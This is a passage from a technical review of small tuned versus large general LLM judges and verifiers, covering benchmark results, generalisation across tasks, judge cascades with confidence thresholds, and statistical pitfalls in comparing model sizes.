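Verifiers often fail at arithmetic, and giving them a calculator takes fewer resources than adding parameters. Feng and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a Python interpreter and a unit converter. They first trained it on about 29,000 examples of successful tool use. They then used reinforcement learning, with a bonus for correct verdicts reached with a tool and a penalty for wrong verdicts reached without one. During this second stage, the model's accuracy when it used a tool rose from 76% to 90%.

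The finished small verifier, which used tools, scored 91.9% on VerifyBench-Hard and 89.7% on the science benchmark. The same team's 32-billion-parameter verifier, which had no tools, scored 90.0% and 86.4%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 88.7% and 87.5%. The small verifier also wrote out some reasoning, so the tools may not explain all of its lead.

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.4-Mini, a general model of unpublished size, without changing its parameters. They had the larger GPT-5.5 study GPT-5.4-Mini's mistakes on 5,000 examples and write small pieces of code to address the recurring ones. They kept only the code that made no errors on those examples. One piece handles notation in which capital letters matter, such as the corn genotypes AaCCRr and AaCCrr, which are different answers that a program that ignored case would treat as the same.

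In use, the code gives a verdict where one of its rules applies and leaves the other items to GPT-5.4-Mini. It handled 32% of the test items without a single disagreement with the labels. Zhao and colleagues compared the result with the earlier verifiers, mostly using published scores (accuracy in percent):

| Verifier | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
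| xVerify 8B | 83.1 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 87.9 | 86.2 | 90.8 |
| SCI-Verifier 8B | 90.3 | 86.3 | 93.0 |
| CoSineVerifier 4B with tools | 91.9 | 89.7 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, standard prompt | 90.3 | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, new prompt and code | 92.4 | 89.9 | 93.1 |

With a standard prompt and no tuning, GPT-5.4-Mini roughly matched or slightly outperformed CompassVerifier-32B. The 4-billion-parameter CoSineVerifier still beat GPT-5.4-Mini by about 3 points on the science benchmark, so a small tuned verifier could compete with a fairly recent general model. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the full-sized GPT-5.5 as a verifier, so the comparison doesn't show how tuned verifiers fare against the strongest general models. The final row's lead over CoSineVerifier is at most half a point, too small to count as a win.

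There may be little room left for improvement on these benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 cases where their system disagreed with the labels, and attributed 53 to wrong labels or ambiguous questions. If those cases are typical, these flaws account for about two-thirds of the system's 7% error rate, and a perfect verifier would score only about 95%. They judged the cases themselves, so the true share may be lower.

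### Checking claims against a source

Small models can also check whether a document supports a claim. As in answer checking, the judge only has to compare texts already in its prompt. Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced an early example, MiniCheck, in 2024. Its best version had 770 million parameters and was trained partly on supported and unsupported claims written by GPT-4. It matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of existing fact-checking datasets at a small fraction of the cost. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result doesn't show how MiniCheck compares with current general models.

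## What happens when the task, rubric or benchmark changes

Small tuned judges rival large general models mostly on tests that resemble their training data. The smallest xVerify model, for example, had an F1 of 96.7% on its own team's test but 70.0% on VerifierBench, which sets the same task with different items. A tuned judge can do much worse when the form of the task also changes.

### Four tuned judges on one another's tests

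Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, took four judges that other teams had built from 2023 models and ran each one on the others' tests. JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned to compare two responses. Prometheus had learned to score one response at a time, and Auto-J had learned to do both. The last column of the table gives the Pearson correlation with the reference scores, and the other columns give the percentage of verdicts that match the reference:

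| Judge | Parameters | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLM | 7 billion | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM | 7 billion | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J | 13 billion | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus | 13 billion | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | unpublished | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

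These models are several generations old, so the pattern matters more than the scores. Prometheus clearly beat GPT-4 on Prometheus's own test, as it had in Kim and colleagues' results. GPT-4 beat the other three judges even on their own tests, but its lead on JudgeLM's test is hard to interpret because GPT-4 also supplied the reference labels.

When Prometheus had to choose between two responses, it matched the reference on only 16% to 29% of items. Huang and colleagues then had it score the two responses separately and counted the higher-scoring one as its choice, which raised agreement to between 45% and 54%. Much of the failure therefore came from the unfamiliar form of the request, but Prometheus was still 9 to 31 points behind GPT-4. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which had not been trained to score single responses, reached correlations of only about 0.4 on Prometheus's test. Auto-J did better,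 perhaps because its training covered both comparing and scoring.

Changing the rubric did much less harm. Prometheus's correlation was 0.864 on in-domain items and 0.869 on out-of-domain items, whose rubrics were not in its training data. It had been trained on about 1,000 rubrics, so a change of rubric was already a normal part of the task.

None of the four judges had trained on multi-turn conversations. On MT-Bench, a set of such conversations with human verdicts, they were between 48.7% and 55.2% accurate, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

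### Polished wrong answers and single criteria

The LLMBar benchmark has one set of ordinary answer pairs and four adversarial sets, in which the wrong answer is more fluent, longer or otherwise more polished than the right one. GPT-4 chose correctly on 64% to 77% of the adversarial pairs, depending on the set, while the tuned judges scored 17% to 47%. Guessing would give 50%, so the tuned judges were systematically choosing the polished answer. They also did worse than GPT-4 on the ordinary pairs, scoring 53% to 70% against its 93.5%.

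Huang and colleagues also tested how well the models judge a single quality. On ToxicChat, where the judge must decide whether a message is toxic, Auto-J had an F1 of 52.2% and a 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 58.1%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4. Changing the prompt made little difference to Auto-J or Prometheus. Prometheus's accuracy was 77.1% with a prompt about toxicity and 81.2% with its original prompt, which didn't mention toxicity, and Auto-J's was 87.4% and 87.7%. Huang and colleagues conclude that both models had lost the ability to follow general instructions. Their SALAD-Bench result is evidence against this for Auto-J, which was right 86.9% of the time on that safety test with a prompt about safety and 71.8% with its original prompt.

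Changing the prompt mostly failed to improve the tuned judges. When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept the output format from their training and gave no reasoning first. Worked examples lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. They also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%, so this problem isn't limited to tuned judges.

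### Do tuned judges act as classifiers?

Huang and colleagues argue that tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, which sorts one kind of input into a fixed set of labels and has little other use. To test this, they trained three judges of their own on the training data of each of the four judges. The first was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, which wrote its verdicts as text. The second was Vicuna with its text output replaced by a new layer that produces only a label or a score. The third and smallest was DeBERTa, which has about a twentieth of Vicuna's parameters and can't write text.

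| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna, writing text | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, label or score only | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, label or score only | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.835 |

DeBERTa nearly matched Vicuna on three of the four tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that it failed on Auto-J's test because many of those items exceed the 512 tokens it can read. On the other three, Vicuna gained little from being able to write text or from having twenty times as many parameters. Size also made little difference between the tuned essay scorers of 149 million and 8 billion parameters.

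The three judges' scores on Prometheus's test correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. This agreement among the judges is weaker evidence for the classifier view than their failure to respond to changed prompts, because any models that learn from the same labels should agree closely, whether or not they keep their other abilities.

Huang and colleagues didn't run the untuned versions of the judges on the changed tasks. Small models from 2023 may already have been poor at choosing between polished answers before tuning. The comparison with GPT-4 mixes the effects of tuning and size, so it can't show how much ability the judges lost through tuning.

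### Newer chatbots and unseen questions

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested both tuned and untuned models, keeping the task the same while changing the items. Three models were tuned to pick the correct one of two solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The same chatbot wrote both solutions in a pair, with some pairs coming from older, weaker chatbots and others from newer, stronger ones. A judge scored a point only if it picked correctly with the solutions shown in both orders, so guessing would give about 25%.

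The table gives the percentage of points for judges that had instruction tuning combined with training on pairs of right and wrong verdicts:

| Judge's training | Test items | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older chatbots' solutions | Older chatbots, questions seen in training | 63.4 | 61.4 | 76.9 |
| Older chatbots' solutions | Older chatbots, new questions | 58.5 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
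| Older chatbots' solutions | Newer chatbots, new questions | 55.3 | 53.3 | 65.2 |
| Newer chatbots' solutions | Newer chatbots, new questions | 59.3 | 60.9 | 71.1 |
| No tuning | Newer chatbots, new questions | 27.8 | 29.1 | 38.0 |

The judges did about 5 points better on questions from their training data, even though all the solutions in the tests were new to them. SORRY-Bench's tuned judges had the same kind of advantage.

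The tuned judges lost another 3 to 6 points on solutions from newer chatbots. Singh and colleagues take this as a failure to generalise, but the untuned models also lost 3 to 5 points, so the newer solutions may be harder to judge. There is better evidence that the training data was out of date, since judges trained on newer chatbots' solutions did 4 to 8 points better on them than judges trained on older solutions. These effects were smaller on a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions.

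The 24-billion-parameter judge's score fell the most from the easiest condition to the hardest, by almost 12 points compared with about 8 for the other two tuned judges, but it was still about 10 points ahead of them in the hardest condition. All three tuned judges did far better than the untuned models in every condition, so tuning for a task can leave a judge well ahead even on items it handles less well.

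### The same general judges on three benchmarks

General judges have no task-specific training data to be out of date, but their ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran 21 of them on three sets of paired responses. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs with a chosen and a rejected response. JudgeBench has 350 items in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where one response is objectively correct. The table shows Cohen's kappa for five judges, with each judge's rank among the 21:

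| Judge | Total parameters | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | unpublished | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | unpublished | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 117 billion | 0.441 (12th) | 0.687 (6th) | 0.880 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8 billion | 0.406 (18th) | 0.289 (19th) | 0.616 (21st) |

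Across all 21 judges, the gap between the best and worst kappa was 13.5 points on MT-Bench and 60.4 points on JudgeBench. One 8-billion-parameter judge scores nearly as well as the best commercial models on MT-Bench but has only a third of their kappa on JudgeBench. The 70-billion-parameter Llama is clearly ahead of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen on RewardBench and no better on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues give the largest change in rank, that of Llama 3.3 70B, as 14 places in their abstract and 15 in their results. Their table of ranks supports 15. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the judges ranked 19th and 20th on JudgeBench differ by only 0.006. Ranks on MT-Bench could also change easily, since the 5th and 17th judges there differ by only 0.035.

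The judges had low kappas on MT-Bench even though they matched the experts' choice on 79% to 85% of the pairs that had a clear winner. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. But at that level, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, far above the best judge's 0.511. Their agreement rate leaves out the pairs that experts called a tie, and kappa probably includes them, so trouble recognising ties may explain much of the gap.

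Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the largest position bias, chose the same position about 69% of the time on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, it changed its verdict on 36.7% of the pairs when the responses swapped places, compared with 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning so that the judges worked under similar conditions, and models that normally reason might do better with it on.

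Subject matter can have a similar effect within a single study. In *SLMJury*, the best judges were right on 92% to 97% of mathematics items but only 76% to 80% of items on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Qwen 2.5 judges scored above 90% on mathematics and below 65% on general reasoning, while the scores of Phi-4 and Qwen 3 differed much less between the two.

### Size on familiar and unfamiliar experiments

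Models of many sizes tuned on the same data make it easier to test whether size matters more on unfamiliar tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, did this for a different kind of task, predicting people's choices in psychology experiments. They tuned 14 models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments, then tested them on new participants in those experiments and on 18 experiments absent from the training data.

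The measure was the average loss on the participant's actual choice. The table shows how much lower the loss was for a model with ten times as many parameters, in the two families that Oh and Gobet could compare most fairly:

| Test | Qwen3, untuned | Qwen3, tuned | Llama 3, untuned | Llama 3, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments in the training data | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.177 | 0.026 |
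| Unseen experiments | 0.118 | 0.104 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Tuning removed most of the benefit of size on the experiments in the training data, where a tenfold larger Qwen3 gave the actual choice a probability only about 1% higher on average. On unseen experiments, the probability was still about 11% higher. Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and no tuning on choices did worse than all 14 tuned models on the training experiments, but only three of them beat it on the unseen ones.

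Training more parameters could also make up for a smaller model on familiar experiments. When Oh and Gobet fine-tuned Qwen3 models with LoRA, the 0.6-billion-parameter version with a rank of 64 reached a loss of 0.513, about the same as the 14-billion-parameter version with a rank of 4 (0.516). They didn't report the same effect on unseen experiments.

When Oh and Gobet replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with vague placeholders but kept the layout, the small models' predictions became worse than chance. The models were evidently using the content, so their trouble with new experiments doesn't seem to come from a crude shortcut like the one in Xu and Gao's logs.

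This evidence about judges is indirect, because predicting a choice differs from judging an answer. Singh and colleagues' results match it only in part, because their 24-billion-parameter judge was well ahead on familiar questions too.

### The case for a judge with one job

A tuned judge is usually meant for a fixed task. A testing company that marks every essay on one scale doesn't need its scorer to compare chatbot replies, and it can test the scorer on the kind of essay it will mark. Huang and colleagues agree that task-specific models remain useful because they are accurate in-domain and cheap to run. They object to treating such a judge as a general substitute for GPT-4.

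The defence is weaker if the items change while the task stays the same. A company that judges its own chatbot will keep replacing it, and Singh and colleagues' results suggest that the judge should be retrained each time. Retraining needs new labels, which use up part of the savings from the judge's low running cost. Singh and colleagues also tried a cheaper option, giving the old judge one more pass of training on newer solutions. They call this a good compromise, but it helped little with newer chatbots' answers to new questions. The 24-billion-parameter judge went from 65.4% to 66.1%, while one trained on the newer solutions from the start reached 69.7%.

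*JudgePanel* (2026) reports that specialised judges tuned for general use instead of one fixed task, including two with 70 billion parameters, didn't consistently beat general models across JudgeBench, RewardBench and two other benchmarks. The paper's own judge, with about a fifth as many parameters as those two, did beat the general models on average, so a small tuned judge with wide coverage may be possible.

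### Sending uncertain items to a larger judge

A team can also use both kinds of judge, in an arrangement called a cascade:

1. A cheap judge gives a verdict on every item, along with a measure of its confidence.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the verdict stands.
3. Otherwise a larger judge assesses the item from scratch, and its verdict replaces the first one.

Huang and colleagues built a cascade from their tuned judges and GPT-4. They measured a judge's confidence by the entropy of its output, averaged over tokens, with lower entropy meaning higher confidence. A judge that gives two verdicts probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.20, while probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67. They also subtracted the entropy of the untuned version of the same model, but this made little difference on average.

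When GPT-4 judged the half of the items on which each model was less confident, average accuracy over four tests rose from 69.7% to 77.5% for JudgeLM and from 69.1% to 77.2% for Auto-J. GPT-4 alone reached 78.9%, so both combinations came within two points of it for half the fees.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with current models. The first judge was JEV, a commercial service that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. JEV's developer hasn't published its size, so the study is evidence about cascades rather than about small models. JEV cost about 4 cents per 1,000 verdicts, and GPT-6 about $12. JEV was within about three points of GPT-6 on tasks where the text alone is enough to reach a verdict, but 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles.

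The fee for a cascade, as a share of the fee for the large judge alone, is roughly:

relative fee = relative fee of the cheap judge + share of items sent on

With JEV the first term is under 0.01, even though it judged every pair in both orders. Li and colleagues set a confidence threshold of 0.9 in advance and tried the cascade on 1,610 new pairs:

| Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Share sent to GPT-6 | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
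| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |

The cascade could beat GPT-6 because the two judges made mistakes on different items, but the saving shrank on benchmarks where JEV was weak. On two further sets of difficult pairs, JEV alone scored 76.1%, and the cascade matched GPT-6's 90.2% only by sending 74% of the pairs on to GPT-6. It still saved about a quarter of the fee.

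### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that works on one kind of item may be too lenient on another, so Li and colleagues recommend setting it on about 100 labelled items from the new task. The team runs both judges on all of them and picks the lowest threshold at which the cascade is at most two points less accurate than the larger judge.

The measured loss is a poor guide with so few items. In Li and colleagues' simulations, a threshold chosen that way went on to lose more than two points in 40% to 50% of cases. They get a safer choice by requiring:

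average difference − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

The difference for each item is 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the larger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. Here s is the standard deviation of those differences and n is the number of items. In one set of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which would pass the simple rule. The stricter formula gave −0.043, so the threshold rose to 0.95, where the cascade lost nothing. This formula reduced the risk of losing more than two points to about 5%.

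*Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a related approach that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. Its cascade of judges was often more precise than the strongest judge alone.

### Where confidence fails

A cascade needs a first judge that is less confident when it is wrong. Li and colleagues replaced JEV with general models that anyone can download. With Qwen3 32B, the cascade was about as accurate as GPT-6 but saved only 21% of the fees on RewardBench and 4% on JudgeBench, before counting the cost of running Qwen. With GPT-oss 120B, it saved far more but lost 7.4 points of accuracy on JudgeBench.

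A cascade saves almost nothing if its first judge is close to guessing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a cascade that passed on 92% to 100% of its items for this reason, and advises against building one when the first judge is less than 60% accurate.

A cascade also can't fix mistakes that both judges make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, on seven sets of items with rubrics, a cascade could match the best language-model judge at 6% to 47% of the cost. But it rarely did much better than that judge, because the judges tended to be wrong on the same items.

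Like the tuned judges from 2023, JEV was more prone to error when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one. In those cases it was wrong on 26 of the 151 pairs it judged with 0.90 to 0.95 confidence, compared with 7 of 136 when the two answers had the same style. A confidence threshold of 0.99 would let the cascade match GPT-6 on the pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer, but it would send on 76% of them. No threshold would help with general chatbot responses without a reference. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were right on only 54% to 56% of those, with an average confidence above 0.9.

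## Separating size from family, training and chance

A team deciding whether it needs a large judge, alone or behind a small one, has to rely on studies that compare models of different sizes. Many of these comparisons can't separate the effect of size from chance or from other differences between the models.

### Too few models

Dussert's correlation of −0.39 between a model's parameter count and the compliance scores of its own replies comes from four models. Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.928, Qwen3 1.7B 0.926, Mistral 7B 0.919 and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) 0.913, so the best and worst differed by only 0.015.

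Fisher's transformation gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation r calculated from n models:

1. Convert the correlation to z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For −0.39, z is −0.41.
2. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The standard error is 1/√(n − 3), which is 1 for four models, so z runs from −2.37 to 1.55.
3. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1). The 95% interval for the correlation is −0.98 to 0.91.

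Four models are too few to distinguish a nearly perfect negative relation from a nearly perfect positive one. Leaving out only Qwen gives a correlation of about −0.06, and leaving out only Phi-4-mini gives about −0.79.

The ranking of the four models as judges is also unstable. Each judge answered four yes-or-no questions per item, and Dussert repeated the test with the questions in other orders. The table gives agreement with the reference answers, in percent:

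| Judge | Original order | Reversed | Shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9 | 74.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3 | 58.2 | 57.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |

Phi-4-mini was the best judge in two of the orders and Gemma in the third. Mistral, the largest, had the same score on every criterion in all three, so it may have been giving much the same answers whatever the question. Dussert puts the uncertainty on a single criterion at about 30 points either way, because there are only 49 items.

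Eighteen models are better than four, but still not many. Rangel and Davalos found a rank correlation of 0.37 between total parameters and essay-scoring agreement, for which the same calculation gives an interval of roughly −0.12 to 0.71. The data are consistent with their conclusion that size does not predict agreement, but also with a strong positive trend. If the true correlation were 0.37, a study of 18 models would find it significant only about one time in three. Raising that to four times in five would take about 55 models.

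Scoring more essays would make each model's score more precise, but it wouldn't solve this, because there would still be only 18 models, several of them closely related models from one developer. The remedy is to add models and publish the interval, so readers can see which trends the data rule out.

### Families differ in more than size

Extra models help isolate the effect of size only if they are comparable. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tuned five models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters for relation extraction, a labelling task similar in form to a narrow assessment task. The model receives a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them from a fixed list, such as "educatedAt" for a person and a school.

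Across the five models, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 0.129 in F1. But the models came from three families, Qwen, SmolLM and Llama, which differ in their pretraining text, their instruction tuning and the way they split text into tokens. Christou and Tsoumakas acknowledge that they can't separate size from family in this comparison, so they also compared sizes within two of the families. The last column below divides each gain by the logarithm (base 10) of the increase in size, to put all three rows on one scale:

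| Models | Gain in F1 | 95% interval for the gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion | 0.037 | 0.009 to 0.067 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM, 0.36 to 3 billion | 0.132 | 0.070 to 0.215 | 0.14 |
| All five models | not applicable | not applicable | 0.13 |

The SmolLM comparison doesn't isolate size either, because the smaller model is a SmolLM2 and the larger is a SmolLM3, which has newer training data. The two Qwen models are from the same generation, and their gain per tenfold increase in size is well under half the figure for all five models. Adjusting for family barely changed the five-model figure (0.114). The adjustment gives each family its own starting level but assumes that size has the same effect in every family, and these results contradict that assumption.

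Comparing sizes within one model family and release isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different families, because developers usually train all the sizes on similar text with a similar recipe. They may still tune each size differently, and one family's result may not hold for another. Testing several families and reporting each separately shows whether the result holds across them.

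Excluding failed runs can affect the size trend as much as the choice of model family. When Christou and Tsoumakas tuned the two Qwen models without worked examples on general text, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 0.277 and the 0.5-billion version 0.714. The larger model had often answered with labels from the wrong dataset's list. They left this result out of the size trend, along with a SmolLM3 model that scored zero because it wrote out reasoning instead of a label. These exclusions are defensible for measuring what the models can do, but anyone who deploys a judge has to deal with such failures. They trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear whether the failures would recur.

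### Unpublished and ambiguous sizes

Commercial models are hard to include in a size comparison because their developers rarely publish parameter counts. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, tested whether size improves grammaticality judgements. Three chatbots judged whether each of 40 sentences was grammatical, ten times per sentence. The paper lists Bard at 137 billion parameters, ChatGPT-3.5 at 175 billion and ChatGPT-4 at 1.5 trillion, and uses size as the only predictor of performance.

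ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time, more often than Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and the 80 people who did the same task (76.1%). Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from each other. Dentella and colleagues conclude that size matters, but not enough to remove the differences between models and people, since ChatGPT-4 was worse than people at spotting ungrammatical sentences.

None of the three parameter counts is certain. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size in its technical report, and the 175 billion figure is the one it published for GPT-3, an earlier model. The 137 billion figure is for LaMDA, which Bard used at launch, but Google had moved Bard to PaLM 2 by the time of the test in September 2023.

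Even if the order of sizes is right, the largest of three models would come first by luck one time in three. ChatGPT-4 was also newer than ChatGPT-3.5, and Dentella and colleagues tested it after the earlier model's results had gone online, so its training data may have included the test sentences. Bard's training data could also have included them, but Bard did not clearly benefit.

Estimated model sizes can create an apparent trend. In *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), 17 models answered 236 questions about language and literature, and experts marked the answers. The rank correlation between size and average score was 0.68 (p = 0.003), but this included estimated sizes for the three proprietary models, which were also the three best. Among the 14 models with published sizes, the study found no significant correlation between size and answer quality.

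The result for the 14 open models doesn't show that size is irrelevant. Two of them are base models, one of which has 671 billion parameters and scored 2.7%, so differences in training pull the trend down. The paper's abstract reports no significant association between size and "partial-credit performance", but that refers to the number of half-right answers, which could stay level while larger models turn wrong answers into half-right ones and half-right answers into right ones.

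*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tries to estimate the missing sizes by quizzing 201 models on obscure facts, on the principle that storing more facts takes more parameters. The 90% interval for an estimate runs about threefold in either direction, so an estimate of 300 billion could mean anything from 100 to 900 billion. That is precise enough to separate a 10-billion-parameter model from a trillion-parameter one, but not to rank most commercial models against each other. The estimates also risk circularity, because a judge that knows more facts will get a higher size estimate and may judge better because of those facts.

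*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) notes that comparisons of closed and open models are ambiguous when nobody can control for parameter count. The safest remedy is to leave closed models out of any size trend and show their scores as reference points.

Published parameter counts can be ambiguous too, because one model can have more total parameters than another but fewer active ones. gpt-oss-120b has nearly four times as many total parameters as Gemma 4 31B, but Gemma has six times as many active parameters. Gemma scored essays much better in Rangel and Davalos's test, which is evidence for an effect of size by active count but against it by total count.

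Rangel and Davalos found a stronger correlation with active parameters (0.58, from 13 models), but its 95% interval is about 0.04 to 0.86 and overlaps heavily with the interval for total parameters, so the result doesn't show which count to use. Some of their total counts are also uncertain, since two come from model names on the hosting service and others lack a confirming source. A size comparison should therefore give both counts for each model and say where they come from.

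### Tuned against untuned

A comparison between a tuned small model and an untuned large one changes size and training at once. Separating them takes four results:

| | Untuned | Tuned on the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | A | B |
| Large model | C | D |

C − A is the effect of size without tuning, and D − B is the effect of size after tuning. The pair claim is about B − C, which can be rewritten as:

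B − C = (B − A) − (C − A)

A small tuned model is more reliable than a large untuned one if tuning improves the small model more than extra size improves an untuned one. This comparison doesn't include a tuned large model, so it can't show whether a large model would still be better after the same tuning.

Christou and Tsoumakas's main comparison doesn't include a tuned large model. Their tuned Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged an F1 of 0.828 on seven general datasets, compared with 0.693 for untuned GPT-5.4 and 0.662 for untuned Claude Sonnet 4.6. They attribute the small model's lead to task tuning, not to any intrinsic strength of small models. RoBERTa, an older model with 125 million parameters that outputs only a label, reached 0.826 after tuning, which supports their explanation.

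The tuned Qwen model had two worked examples in its prompt and the commercial models had none. A tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model without examples still reached 0.821, so the examples don't explain the lead.

SORRY-Bench compares small and large safety judges, tuned and untuned, within the Llama 3 family. The tuned 8-billion-parameter judge beat the untuned 70-billion-parameter one by 0.093 in kappa, but was slightly behind both the tuned 70-billion-parameter judge and a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The small tuned judge's advantage therefore held only against the untuned large model.

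General instruction tuning can distort a size comparison in the same way. Foster and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned models of two very different sizes. The figures are average scores from human markers, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Model | Total parameters | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 2.5 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 2.7 | 40.5 |

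The tuned Ministral, the smaller model, beats the base DeepSeek by 32 points. With training held equal, the larger model leads by 0.2 points among base models and 5.6 among tuned ones. These small gaps aren't a good estimate of the effect of size because the models come from different families and the base models scored close to zero. The base models also had a shorter limit on their answers.

Another way to equalise training is to use only untuned models. *Inside the Scorer* (2026), a study of how essay-scoring models represent a rubric internally, uses 25 base models so that instruction tuning can't affect the comparison. They have between 0.13 and 10.31 billion parameters and come from 14 families, so family still varies. This design is less realistic because, as the paper notes, testing companies typically use tuned scorers.

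If researchers can't tune the large model, they can at least give it similar help by using the small model's labelled tuning items as worked examples in the large model's prompt, or as the human-scored set for post-hoc calibration.

### Who supplied the labels

Sometimes one large model labels both the training data and the test data. If that model agrees with people on 90% of pass-or-fail items and a small judge copies it perfectly, the small judge will match 100% of the test labels but agree with people on only 90% of the items.

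Suppose another judge agrees with people on 95% of items, and its errors are unrelated to those of the labelling model, which agrees with people on 90%. The two match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86 of items. The copy therefore scores 14 points higher than this judge on the model's labels, but would score 5 points lower on human labels.

Christou and Tsoumakas's two literary datasets suggest how large this effect could be. GPT-4o labelled PG-Fiction, a set of passages from novels. The instructions gave it 48 relations to choose from, but it invented 90 more. Christou and Tsoumakas therefore scored the dataset twice, once with all the labels and once with the invented ones counted as "no relation". They describe the other dataset, Biographical, as human-annotated. The table gives F1:

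| Test set | Tuned SmolLM3 3B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PG-Fiction, all labels | 0.749 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| PG-Fiction, the 48 intended labels | 0.757 | 0.440 | 0.448 |
| Biographical | 0.917 | 0.832 | 0.725 |

The tuned model leads GPT-5.4 by 0.425 in the first row and by 0.085 in the last. Restricting PG-Fiction to the intended labels helped both commercial models a lot and barely changed the tuned one, which had learned GPT-4o's habits from the training data.

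Comparing the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of label source, though, because relations in fiction are often implicit and PG-Fiction has many more labels to choose from. People also probably didn't label all of Biographical by hand, since its full training set has 1.35 million examples. About 23% of Biographical's test examples also appear word for word in the training data. Removing them lowered SmolLM3's score to 0.903 and GPT-5.4's to 0.820, so SmolLM3's lead hardly changed.

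The choice of model to mark the answers can affect a ranking even if none of the ranked models trained on its labels. Foster and colleagues used both GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3 14B to mark one set of answers. Of the 17 models, gpt-oss-120b ranked second by Qwen's marks and eleventh by Sol's. It also ranked eleventh when human experts marked a separate set of answers. Sol's marks put Sol itself above Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the experts' marks put Gemini above Sol. People should label the test set, or at least a large enough sample to measure how often the labelling model agrees with them.

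### Paired tests and what to report

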